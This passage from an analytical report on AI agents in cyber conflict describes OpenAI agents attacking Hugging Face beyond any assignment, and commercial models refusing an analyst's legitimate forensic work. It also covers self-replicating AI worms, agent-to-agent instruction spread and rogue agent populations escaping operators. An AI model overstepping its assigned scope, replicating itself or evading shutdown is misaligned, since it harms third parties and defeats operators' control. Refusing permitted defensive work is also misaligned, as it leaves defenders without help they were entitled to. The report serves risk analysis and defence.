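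Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions, which ran from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July (Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who had access to OpenAI's records, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

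The intruding agents were busiest on the Saturday, when they took 7,677 actions, more than five a minute. This figure comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a company blog's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The attack worked because the agents lost almost nothing when an action failed and needed only a few to succeed.

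Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security signals, and it eventually detected the intrusion from a combination of signals. But noze notes that several of the company's security tools had raised alerts earlier, and that the company had not connected them or raised their priority in time. Late on Saturday evening, the intruders gained administrator control of several internal groups of servers. Their last recorded action came more than 39 hours later, after the security team had cut off network access. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

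The team then had to find out what the intruders had touched, but nobody could read 17,600 actions quickly enough by hand. It first sent large quantities of real attack commands to commercial models. According to Forlini, Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated an analyst studying an attack like someone carrying one out. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the logs, which contained stolen credentials, stayed within the company. The full analysis, which included decoding the intruders' traffic, recovered four times as many secrets as a simple search of the logs.

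The lasting damage was small. The intruders opened five datasets containing solutions to hacking tests and read an internal database without altering it. They could also have changed the company's source code, but its reviewers found no unauthorised changes. The team rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the exposed credentials. Most of this account comes from Hugging Face, although OpenAI says outside specialists, including the security firm CrowdStrike, have been helping to validate it.

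Hugging Face was also lucky in how the intruding agents behaved. Adrien Carreira, one of the report's writers, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they sent it as a dry run, which changes nothing. Attackers who wanted to wipe those servers would have had more than a day and a half of administrator control to do it.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke certain credentials, it had already done so. Who was responsible could still have mattered a great deal to governments. Schneier, a security expert, thinks the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

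### The timing race

Defenders contain an intrusion if

D + R < A

where D is the time from the start of the attack until they recognise it, R is the time they then need to cut the intruder off, and A is the time the attacker needs to reach its goal.

An attack that needs three hours, about as long as the fastest ARTEX intrusions took to gain privileged access, might first trigger an alert after 30 minutes. At a company with analysts on duty, the alert would wait an hour in a queue, and an analyst would then investigate for half an hour, as at Elastic before automation. A manager would take an hour to approve disconnecting an important system, the delay that Florian Roth of Nextron Systems described, and staff would need 15 minutes to disconnect it. An AI agent would start immediately and investigate in three minutes. If the company had approved the response in advance, the agent would decide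 and act in about two more. Apart from Elastic's timings and Roth's hour, these numbers are guesses.

| Minutes | Human team | AI investigates, person decides | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until first alert | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Waiting in queue | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigation | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| **D: recognition** | **120** | **33** | **33** |
| Decision | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Carrying it out | 15 | 15 | 1 |
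| **R: response** | **75** | **75** | **2** |
| **Total (attacker needs 180)** | **195** | **108** | **35** |

The human team is 15 minutes too late. With AI doing the investigation, the company has 72 minutes to spare, even if a manager takes an hour to decide. So a three-hour attack is a good reason to automate the judging of alerts, but a weak reason to take the decision away from people.

Suppose instead that a faster attacker needs only an hour and triggers an alert after ten minutes. A defence that waits for a person to decide takes 88 minutes in total, which is too slow, while a fully automated one takes 15. As attacks speed up, companies will feel more pressure to let agents disconnect systems on their own, including systems that customers depend on.

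The weakest assumption is that an early alert leads anyone to recognise the attack. Hugging Face had the alerts but took days to recognise what was happening, so a faster response after that would have gained it very little. Nights and weekends also lengthen D. If nobody looks at Harrow Valley's alerts until eight in the morning, an attacker who starts at three has five hours.

R also has to cover the intruder's last foothold, not just the first one defenders find. At Hugging Face, the agents had spread across eleven servers by Saturday night, so isolating one server would have hindered them only slightly.

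The defending agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had an easier task than most companies will. They started at the same time as the attacker or earlier, so D was effectively zero. On the 6-machine and 30-machine networks, they finished their first round of protection in 3 to 15 minutes, while the attacker needed at least 22 minutes to capture its first file even when there was no defender.

### Who gains more from automation

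*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers have the advantage. An attacker can tolerate many failures because each attempt takes few resources and a few successes make up for the rest. An agent that succeeds against 1 percent of targets will get into about ten if it tries a thousand. A defender has no such tolerance for error. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that an attacking agent needs only one unforeseen weakness, while the defence has to secure every possible path.

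Once an attacker is inside a network, the later stages favour defenders, who may need to catch the intruder only once. If there are five such stages and a 30 percent chance of detection at each, defenders catch the intruder 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). An attack on one particular network would therefore usually fail, but an attacker who tried fifty networks would get all the way through about eight of them, assuming that the outcomes are independent.

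An attacker's chances depend heavily on whether it needs one specific target. A state trying to get into a single well-guarded military network is unlikely to succeed and may give itself away by trying. If it wants to disrupt several sectors instead, it can attack whichever utilities and hospitals turn out to be weak. Structural damage is closer to the second case, so the worst-defended organisations matter more than their size suggests.

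Defenders have an advantage because they can give their agents a map of the network, administrators' passwords and full access to the logs, while an attacker has to discover all this. This probably explains much of the defending agents' success in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, although many real organisations have only a rough idea of what is on their own networks.

Defenders can also patch at scale. When a software maker fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the fix is safe from that flaw. The AI Cyber Challenge showed that a machine can often write the fix in under an hour, but installing it takes longer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* warns that an automatically written patch may open a new weakness or break older software, and calls for systems that can prove a patch safe. Until those exist, someone has to test each patch, which takes longest in control systems. In the meantime, attackers can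 study the published fix to find the flaw and exploit it on systems that haven't been patched.

Small utilities and hospitals are likely to get these benefits last, since many still struggle with ordinary protections. The main obstacle is setting up an agent, rather than the price of the model. Somebody has to connect the agent to old equipment, test it and decide what it may switch off. A hospital can't safely decide that if it doesn't know which machines its intensive care unit relies on. That single Opus agent on the 30-machine network cost $1.31 an hour, so a year of continuous protection at the same rate would cost about $11,500, much less than an analyst's salary.

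Safeguards on commercial AI models can add to defenders' disadvantage, as Hugging Face found. Its analysts lost access to much of the help they wanted during the emergency, while its attackers were not bound by any usage policy. OpenAI has since admitted the company to a programme that gives vetted defenders freer use of its models for security work. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model tested and running on their own servers before an incident. Both measures are sensible for a technology company, but a rural waterworks is unlikely to take either without outside help.

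Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build hacking agents, confine them to audited cyber ranges, and use the findings to train agents that can only defend. This could reveal weaknesses before an enemy finds them. It would also create very capable attacking agents that somebody could steal.

Attackers will probably gain more than defenders over the next few years, mostly by targeting organisations that are late to adopt automated defence. The experiments don't show that attack has a built-in advantage, and a well-staffed company with good agents could end up safer than it was before either side automated. If Harrow Valley's two security employees go home at six, it would be unlikely to match the human team's 195 minutes.

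## How automated defence and retaliation can cause harm themselves

An automated defence fast enough to cut off an intruder in two minutes can cut off the wrong machine before anyone has checked whether the alarm was real. It can also break a system while repairing it, or retaliate against an innocent party.

The evidence for these harms is uneven. Faulty updates have caused very large outages, though people and ordinary software were responsible, not AI agents. Defending agents have made whole networks unreachable in experiments, but there is no well-known case at a real hospital or power company. Automatic retaliation between states, and a spiral in which two states' agents keep provoking each other, are risks that have so far only been inferred.

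### Wrongful shutdowns

Attacks make up a tiny share of what happens on a network, so even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose Harrow Valley Electric's network generates a million events a day, such as logins and file requests. A defending agent mistakes 0.01 percent of the harmless ones for attacks and isolates the machine involved each time:

1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 wrongful isolations a day

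If ten of the day's events belong to an attack and the agent catches them all, it will isolate machines 110 times, and about 9 percent of those isolations will be correct. To isolate a machine by mistake only once a month, it would need a false-alarm rate of one in 30 million.

In practice, agents mostly judge alerts rather than raw events, and an average organisation gets about 1,230 alerts a day. An error rate of 0.01 percent would mean one wrongful isolation every eight days. The rate is likely to be higher, though, because alerts are events that already look suspicious. At the 1.8 percent error rate of Zhang, Goel and Ahmad's design, there would be 22 wrongful isolations a day.

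The harm depends on which machine the agent isolates. In a hospital, losing a receptionist's laptop is a nuisance, but if the agent isolates the medication records server, nurses on every ward lose access to patients' doses and allergies and have to rely on paper copies, if there are any.

In a power plant, isolating an engineer's workstation may have no immediate effect, because the PLCs usually go on running the instructions they already have. Isolating the computers that display temperatures and pressures is worse, since operators who can't tell whether the plant is safe may have to shut it down. If the agent cuts a controller off from its sensors, it breaks the control loop, and the safety system may then stop the plant. This protects the machinery but removes the plant's output from the grid.

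Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, report that defending agents can start containment in near real time, but warn that systems become harder to predict and audit as they gain autonomy. Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, describe "self-healing" networks that isolate compromised segments, undo changes and install patches without human help. They cite a reduction in repair time of almost 78.5 percent, but warn of cascading failures if the defence overreacts to harmless events or if an enemy corrupts the data the defence learns from.

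An enemy could also deliberately provoke an overreaction, as Zhang and colleagues warn. An attacker who can't break into Harrow Valley's substations might be able to make them look infected, so that the company's agent disconnects them. This would take less skill than controlling a circuit breaker, and the logs would show that the order came from the company's agent.

A mistake at a single company stays fairly small. But if thousands of organisations use the same defending agent, a flaw in it could lead them all to isolate the same kind of machine at the same time (a common-mode failure).

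### Faulty and hurried updates

Ordinary security software has already failed in many places at once. On 19 July 2024, with no attacker involved, the security company CrowdStrike remotely installed a faulty update to the software that protects its customers' computers. *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI* (McManus, 2024) reports that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices and stranded thousands of people at airports. TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* quotes an estimate of $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies alone. Customers let security companies change their machines remotely so that protection arrives quickly, but this also allows a faulty update to spread quickly.

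The number of updates has since risen sharply, largely because AI models find so many flaws. Microsoft's November 2026 release fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Companies that rush to install updates have less time to check whether a fix breaks anything.

If one fix in a thousand broke something important, a company that needed all 63 fixes a month could expect a breakage about every 16 months. At 1,235 fixes a month, it could expect more than one breakage a month. The failure rate is invented, and no company needs every fix, but expected breakages would rise about twentyfold whatever the rate.

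A run of outages in November 2026 made this problem look more widespread than the evidence supports. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) reports an analysis that found no worse sequence since August 2013. The four most prominent outages had different causes:

| Began | Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and related services, for almost 24 hours | A defect in an earlier fix, extra traffic and missing servers |
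| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flight departures across the US, for about 4.5 hours | A router installation that flooded the network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some banking transactions | A software bug |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal classified network | Security patching |

Only the NSA outage clearly fits the pattern of a hurried patch. AI had helped uncover two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that roughly 70 percent of websites use. According to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, the FBI, the NSA and CISA urged organisations on 21 October to patch immediately, or to take their systems offline if they couldn't.

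Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, later said that some patched systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up as expected. Los Angeles Times' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026) reports that the agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance" and said its mission-critical capabilities still worked. The two accounts are compatible, because installing patches is a kind of maintenance. Neither Clayton nor the agency suggested that an AI agent installed the patch. AI's known role was finding the flaws, which started the rush to patch them.

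Microsoft's outage also began with a fix, though the company had not rushed it. Microsoft introduced the fix in July, rolled it out over several weeks and saw no problems for more than three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Its tests missed the defect because they used weaker machines and different traffic. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic backup measure moved traffic from the Teams chat service onto the servers that also handled email. Nearly 14 percent of those servers were already offline for an unrelated reason, so each remaining server had about 16 percent more work than it would have had with all of them running.

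Then the defect began disabling servers. Microsoft's systems automatically sent each failed server's work to the remaining ones, which caused more of them to fail. If half the servers fail, each remaining server has to do twice its normal work. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding.

Restarted servers failed again under the backlog. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes how engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, patch it, restart it again and put it back. Microsoft ruled out an attack and any involvement of AI tools, but the case still shows how automation meant to keep a service running can spread a fault, even within one company that controls every machine.

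The FAA outage followed the installation of a new router and had nothing to do with closing a security flaw. Bryan Bedford, the agency's head, told Congress that a technician from the contractor L3Harris had forced the installation through without knowing that the main fibre line was faulty. Signals then flooded the network over a backup copper line, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the instability reached 17 of the 22 centres that direct planes between airports.

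After the network fault, the FAA stopped departures as a precaution. This was probably the right decision, but it contributed to cancellations, which Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* put at more than 2,000. On the same day, Workday, which runs personnel systems for about 11,500 organisations, deliberately shut customers out to protect data after a test of its emergency backup site unexpectedly connected to live databases. The people who made these decisions had some idea of the disruption they would cause, but an agent can't weigh that disruption if it has no information about what depends on the system it shuts down.

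The government and the companies found no evidence of an attack in any of these outages. Clayton said officials could be "fairly confident" that no state was responsible (*Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'*, 2026). Suspicion had spread anyway, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated a contact's theory that a superintelligence was to blame, while saying he was 98 percent certain there had been no cyberattack (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, 2026).

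An FAA outage in 2023 raised similar fears until the agency found that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to KIOS's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). In each case, people had time to look for an ordinary explanation, but a system that retaliates automatically would not wait for one.

### Retaliation without a human decision

In August 2014, The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* described MonsterMind, a project that would watch internet traffic for patterns indicating a foreign attack and could retaliate without human involvement. The account came from a magazine interview with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked NSA documents the year before.

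Snowden said the program was still being developed. SecurityWeek adds that the magazine had reviewed some of the leaked documents. The NSA declined to comment on the specifics, and no public evidence shows that it finished or used the program. The reports are reasonable evidence that the agency explored automatic responses, but the claim that these would include counter-attacks depends largely on Snowden's account.

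Dubber and Lazar expect a "cyber dead hand" to appeal to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. This agent would attack without human input if its state lost its leadership or its internet connection. They also think competition would push states to deploy such agents before fully testing them.

MonsterMind would have reacted to suspicious traffic, whereas a cyber dead hand could react to a loss of communications, which has many causes other than an attack. An island state that depends on two undersea cables could lose both in an earthquake. The system's designers might therefore require a second sign, such as an hour without contact with the leaders. If each sign appeared falsely on one random day every hundred years, the two would almost never coincide. But the signs are not independent, because the earthquake that broke the cables could also cut off the leaders' phones.

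Adding more conditions would make a false launch less likely but a failure to retaliate more likely, the same tension found in the "always/never" requirement for nuclear weapons. The leaders also couldn't count on cancelling an attack, because the system is meant for situations in which nobody can reach it.

Even when an attack is real, an automatic response can hit the wrong party. Attackers have two main ways to disguise where their traffic comes from:

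- **Forging.** Each packet of internet traffic carries a source address, and the sending computer fills it in. An attacker can write somebody else's address there. The replies then go to that address, so this works well for floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a server, but badly for intrusions, where the attacker has to read the replies.
- **Relaying.** The attacker first breaks into a computer elsewhere, perhaps in a hospital, and attacks from there. The source address is then genuine, and checking it only confirms that the traffic came from the hospital.

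In Snowden's example, somebody in China makes an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States ends up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". To find the real source, investigators have to follow the connection back through each relay, often using records that only the relay's owner holds. If there are three relays and an agent has a 90 percent chance of tracing each one correctly, it will identify the attacker 73 percent of the time (0.9³), and more than a quarter of its counter-attacks will hit somebody else.

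The Hugging Face intrusion shows how long it can take to identify an attacker, even when no hostile government is hiding evidence. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 19 July, according to IBTimes UK, six days after their last recorded action. An automatic counter-attack in the meantime would probably have hit either an American company's test or the owners of machines that its agents had taken over.

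Blocking traffic is much safer than retaliating, because the defender doesn't need to know who is behind the attack. Harrow Valley can block traffic from a hospital's hijacked server without harming the hospital much, and can lift the block when it learns more. A counter-attack that wipes the server is harder to undo.

### When two automated defences react to each other

Some defensive steps reach into other people's networks. An agent might scan the computer an attack came from to identify it, disable a server that directs the attack, or hide inside an adversary's network to get early warning of the next attack. To the adversary's agent, all three look like the start of an attack.

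Suppose two states' agents respond to each other in turn, and each response is *r* times as strong as the activity that provoked it. After *n* responses, the activity has changed by a factor of

*r*ⁿ

If *r* is 1.2, activity reaches 38 times its original level after 20 responses. If *r* is 0.8, it falls to about 1 percent. At one response every 30 seconds, 20 responses take ten minutes, while a decision to take an important system offline can take an hour. A small difference in how strongly the designers let the agents respond determines whether an incident grows or fades, even if neither agent malfunctions or is designed to start a war.

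The value of *r* therefore depends mainly on what the agents may do outside their own networks. If both may only block, *r* should be well below 1, because a block gives the other side little to react to. However, a state that blocked all traffic from an adversary with a cyber dead hand could trigger the attack it was trying to prevent.

Wilson and Donnelly use the term "flash wars" for conflicts that move too fast for human oversight. They say that fully autonomous warfare between AI systems is not yet possible. The term echoes the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the best-known case of rule-following programs amplifying one another's effects.

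The two US market regulators reconstructed the crash in a joint report. That afternoon, a large fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

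In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts while increasing their holdings by only about 200. The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones share index was about 9 percent below the previous day's close, but it regained most of the sudden drop within half an hour.

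The comparison shows only that programs can each follow a sensible rule and together produce a result nobody chose. A conflict between cyber agents would be harder to stop or reverse. The exchange could pause trading because all trades in those contracts went through it, but no one can pause two hostile states' networks. Wilson and Donnelly propose "algorithmic circuit breakers", but each state could install them only on its own agents, and whichever paused first would risk being attacked while it waited. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, but the destruction of a turbine cannot be undone that way.

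In another respect, the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trading program can sell in a fraction of a second, but an agent can't damage a network it hasn't yet entered, and even the undefended networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* held the attacker up for more than 20 minutes. Agents could retaliate within seconds only by using access that their state had prepared in advance, and that access would run out as they used it. A real exchange would more likely be a short burst of prepared attacks, with both sides hurriedly disconnecting systems, than a growing spiral. It could still do a lot of damage if the prepared access included power companies' networks.

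### Collisions between allies

Allies' agents could also disrupt one another. Suppose one country has kept a program hidden in an adversary's air-defence network for two years, and its ally's agent breaks into the same network. The agent might remove the program because it looks hostile, or attract so much attention that the adversary finds both. If an agent attacked through servers rented in an allied country, that country's defending agents might also block it partway through.

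Human operators have disrupted an allied operation before. In 2008, according to the Washington Post, the US military dismantled an online forum that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to gather intelligence on extremists. The military knew whose forum it was and went ahead despite the CIA's objections. The operation also unintentionally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. There is no public case of allied AI agents disrupting each other's operations, but they would have less time to consult anyone than those officials had.

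Coordination gets harder as alliances grow. Five countries form 10 pairs whose operations might collide, and NATO's 32 members form 496. Most of those members conduct few attacks abroad, so far fewer pairs are risky, though cheap agents would increase the number. Allies could prevent many collisions by sharing lists of the networks they have entered, but governments guard those lists closely because every adversary could use a leaked list to find the intrusions. Allies might more realistically agree on a few networks that none of their agents may touch unless officials call each other first.

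## How an attack spreads beyond its target, and whether agents could escape their operators

A list of forbidden networks helps only if attacks stay where their operators send them. Several famous attacks spread much further, and none of them involved AI. Even Stuxnet, a worm built to sabotage one Iranian nuclear plant, infected computers in other countries.

### Ordinary code that went too far

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. It destroyed no files, and he seems to have meant it to spread quietly. Within 24 hours it had reached thousands of computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. By a rough estimate at the time, this was 10 percent of all the machines online.

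The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, and usually moved on if the computer reported one. Morris expected some administrators to fake that report, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was too high, and it caused most of the trouble. The worm reached infected computers far more often than he had allowed for, and copies piled up on the same machines until they became too slow to use.

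Two worms in 2017 did far more damage. In May, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). It used an attack tool developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. A security researcher slowed the worm when he registered a web address he had found in its code. He had accidentally triggered a kill switch, because the worm stopped whenever it could reach that address.

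NotPetya followed in June. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Ukraine was the target, but nothing in the code confined the worm to that country. Many of the companies belonged to multinationals, and their Ukrainian offices shared a network with the rest of the firm. The worm used the same leaked tool as WannaCry and also collected passwords from the machines it infected, so a single unpatched computer could give it access to patched ones.

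It hit the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck, a delivery subsidiary of FedEx and even Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Guan and colleagues put the worldwide damage at over $10 billion.

The Viasat attack of 24 February 2022 spread without copying itself. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the management network of a satellite internet service that Ukraine's military used. They sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems. The same satellite served much of Europe, and the German manufacturer Enercon could no longer monitor or reset about 5,800 wind turbines remotely, though the turbines kept generating under their own automatic controls. Repairs took weeks because many of the modems needed replacing.

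The three causes require different precautions. Better testing would probably have revealed Morris's mistake. NotPetya's operators either didn't know how far their victims' networks reached or didn't care. The Viasat attackers may have had full control of their commands and still hit German wind farms, because those shared a supplier with the Ukrainian army. An AI agent that followed its orders exactly could also cause damage beyond its target in this way.

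### Copies made per copy

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, the average number of others that each infected person goes on to infect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) applies the same measure to AI agents. For a worm that copies itself at a steady rate, it is

reproduction number = new copies made per day × days before removal

Suppose each copy gets into one new machine every two days. If defenders take three days to find and remove a copy, the reproduction number is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If they take a day and a half, it is 0.75. Starting from ten copies, the two cases develop like this:

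| Generation | New copies at 1.5 | New copies at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 5th | 76 | 2 |
| 10th | 577 | Fewer than 1 |
| 20th | About 33,000 | 0 |

At 0.75, the worm infects about 40 machines in all, including the first ten, and dies out. The two columns differ only in how quickly defenders remove the worm. As at Harrow Valley Electric, the outcome depends on how long defenders take to recognize the attack and respond, but now they have to be fast enough on many networks at once.

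An AI-driven worm has spread at a rate of roughly one copy every two days in the laboratory. Guan and colleagues built the worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. They released it 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses planted in them. On average, it gained high-level access to 23 machines and copied itself onto 20. When it captured a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to that machine.

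Growth from one copy to about 21 in seven days means each copy made roughly 0.44 new copies per day, if none were lost. At that rate, defenders who removed every copy within two days would hold the reproduction number at 0.88, below the 1 needed for the worm to keep spreading. The worm probably spread faster at first and slowed as it ran out of machines, so its early reproduction number would have been higher. It was still slow compared with older worms such as NotPetya, which took down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

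The AI worm can choose new routes, whereas WannaCry and NotPetya carried a fixed set of methods. A patch for the flaw they both exploited had been available for months before either struck, and companies that had installed it everywhere were safe from WannaCry. Guan and colleagues' worm examines each machine, devises an attack for it and tries another if that fails. It also read newly published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed in 2026, after its model's training had ended.

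Patching is less effective against a worm that can exploit several weaknesses. Suppose there are five common weaknesses, each present on 20 percent of machines, independently of the others. A worm that relies on one of them can enter 20 percent of machines, or none once everyone has fixed that weakness. A worm that can use all five can enter 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵), and fixing one weakness everywhere lowers this only to 59 percent. Defenders would have to rely more on removing copies quickly and on dividing networks so that an infected machine can reach few others.

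No worm grows exponentially for long, because it runs out of machines it can infect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulates an attack that passes between AI agents through the material they share. As uninfected agents become scarce, the reproduction number, which is the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, falls below 1. Among agents infected fairly early, 43 percent infect no others, while the top 20 percent account for 62 percent of the spread. Defenders who know which machines everyone else connects to could therefore prevent many infections by protecting those few.

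Attacks of this type spread when one working agent passes a malicious instruction to the next. They don't need to break into new computers, because the agents are already inside the networks that matter. *AgentWorm* (2026) estimates reproduction numbers of 2.0 to 4.2, depending on the model, if each agent contacts five others per cycle. If operators restored only 5 percent of infected agents each cycle, about 95 percent of agents would end up infected even with the most resistant model. By the paper's formula, operators would have to restore two-thirds every cycle to stop the spread. These are projections from measured success rates, and the five contacts are an assumption. But companies that let their defending agents read one another's reports should probably check for this kind of spread first.

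### A threshold for groups

Researchers usually calculate reproduction numbers as if each copy worked alone. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) find that if copies help one another, whether the group grows can depend on its size.

In their model without cooperation, *N* agents each try to add new agents during an interval of fixed length. A fraction *q* of the attempts succeed, each success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of existing agents are lost. The population changes by

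*N* × (κ*q* − μ)

in each interval. It grows if *q* is greater than μ/κ, however many agents there are. Suppose successes add two agents each and half the population is lost per interval. The threshold is then 0.5 ÷ 2 = 25 percent. If only 20 percent of attempts succeed, a population of ten shrinks by a tenth per interval, and so does a population of ten thousand. The reproduction number in this model is κ*q*/μ, here 0.8.

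Cooperating agents pool their discoveries and make one joint attempt, whose chance of success rises with *N*. If it succeeds, every agent benefits, so the population still gains κ agents per existing agent. Suppose the chance of success is 20 percent for ten agents and 30 percent for a hundred, rising by the same amount each time the number of agents doubles. The population then shrinks if it starts below about 32 agents and grows if it starts above that, even though individual agents are equally skilled in both cases. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

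The percentages here are invented, and Crawley and Tanaka call their own theory a toy. It favours the agents by assuming that larger groups are no easier to detect and that computing power never runs short. But the model suggests a gap in safety testing, because a company that finds ten agents can't sustain themselves has learned little about whether a thousand could. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a target nobody had assigned them, shared what they found.

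### Why a lost agent is harder to remove than a lost drone

A drone that stops obeying its operators eventually runs out of fuel, and somebody can shoot it down before then. Dubber and Lazar say that an AI model on one rack in one data centre is just as fragile. Three properties of software could change this:

- Copying: the agent puts copies of itself on other networks, so that seizing one machine no longer stops it.
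- Distribution: different parts of the agent run on machines in different places and work together, so it has no single location.
- Redundancy: several machines hold the same data, so the rest can carry on and replace whatever defenders remove.

An agent with all three would repair itself after a partial clean-up. Defenders would have to find every fragment, in companies and countries with very different levels of security, and might never be sure they had found them all. Dubber and Lazar admit that a large model split across distant machines would run slowly, because its parts would spend much of their time waiting for data over unreliable connections. They see this as an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years.

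They answer three objections to the wider argument. One is that the agents would be brittle, to which they also reply that WannaCry and NotPetya together did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt. This shows that a crude program can do enormous harm in a few days, but not that it can stay as dangerous, since neither worm remained a threat on the scale of its first week. A lost agent that fails on unfamiliar inputs could wreck many networks and still disappear within a month.

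Copying a large model also creates traffic that defenders could notice. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without timely detection, as in the breach of the health insurer Anthem, and that an agent needn't copy itself everywhere at once. This is a fair answer about moving the model, but running it is harder to hide, because the owner of an expensive AI server is likely to notice when it slows down or the bill goes up. Guan and colleagues' single-GPU worm also weakens the objection, because a smaller model means less data to copy and needs less computing power.

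Dubber and Lazar doubt that states could ban these agents the way treaties have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Attack software is cheap, its use is easy to deny, and a state can't prove which software flaws it knows about without making them useless. Code also leaks, as the Shadow Brokers showed, and a ban might make defenders complacent. These are good reasons not to rely on a ban alone, but one could still help, because if fewer governments built such agents, fewer could lose one.

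When Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025, self-copying was mostly a prediction. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a benchmark from that year in which leading models could do many of the component tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that models could replicate on their own, and Guan and colleagues' results followed a month later. The May paper distinguishes worms that people release deliberately from agents that start copying themselves on their own initiative. It warns that in both cases there is no single way to shut the copies down once they have spread. The tests are much stronger evidence for deliberately released worms, because researchers built the systems to spread.

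### What a lasting rogue population would need

The March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents describes several ways operators could lose control of an agent. The agent might pursue an aim they didn't intend. For example, an agent sent to disrupt a foreign military network might spread into civilian systems and shut down hospitals. An enemy might also take over the agent's command channel and turn it on its owners. Or several agents might interact and cause outages that none of them would have caused alone.

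Most lost agents would probably not last. To become a permanent threat, a population of them would have to meet three conditions.

**Rogue agents must pay for their computing.** A thousand agents running continuously would cost about $96 million a year at GPT-6.2 Astra's cost on the Zero Energy range, about $11 an hour each. They would have to earn this money, steal it or hijack enough computers to avoid the bill. According to the March 2026 report, early agents will probably fail to do this and stop running before they do much damage.

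**It must keep its aims.** An AI agent's objectives could drift over months of copying and adapting, whereas ordinary malware does what its code specifies for as long as it runs. The March 2026 report leaves open whether drift would make an agent more dangerous or less. Either way, copies whose objectives diverged would find it harder to coordinate.

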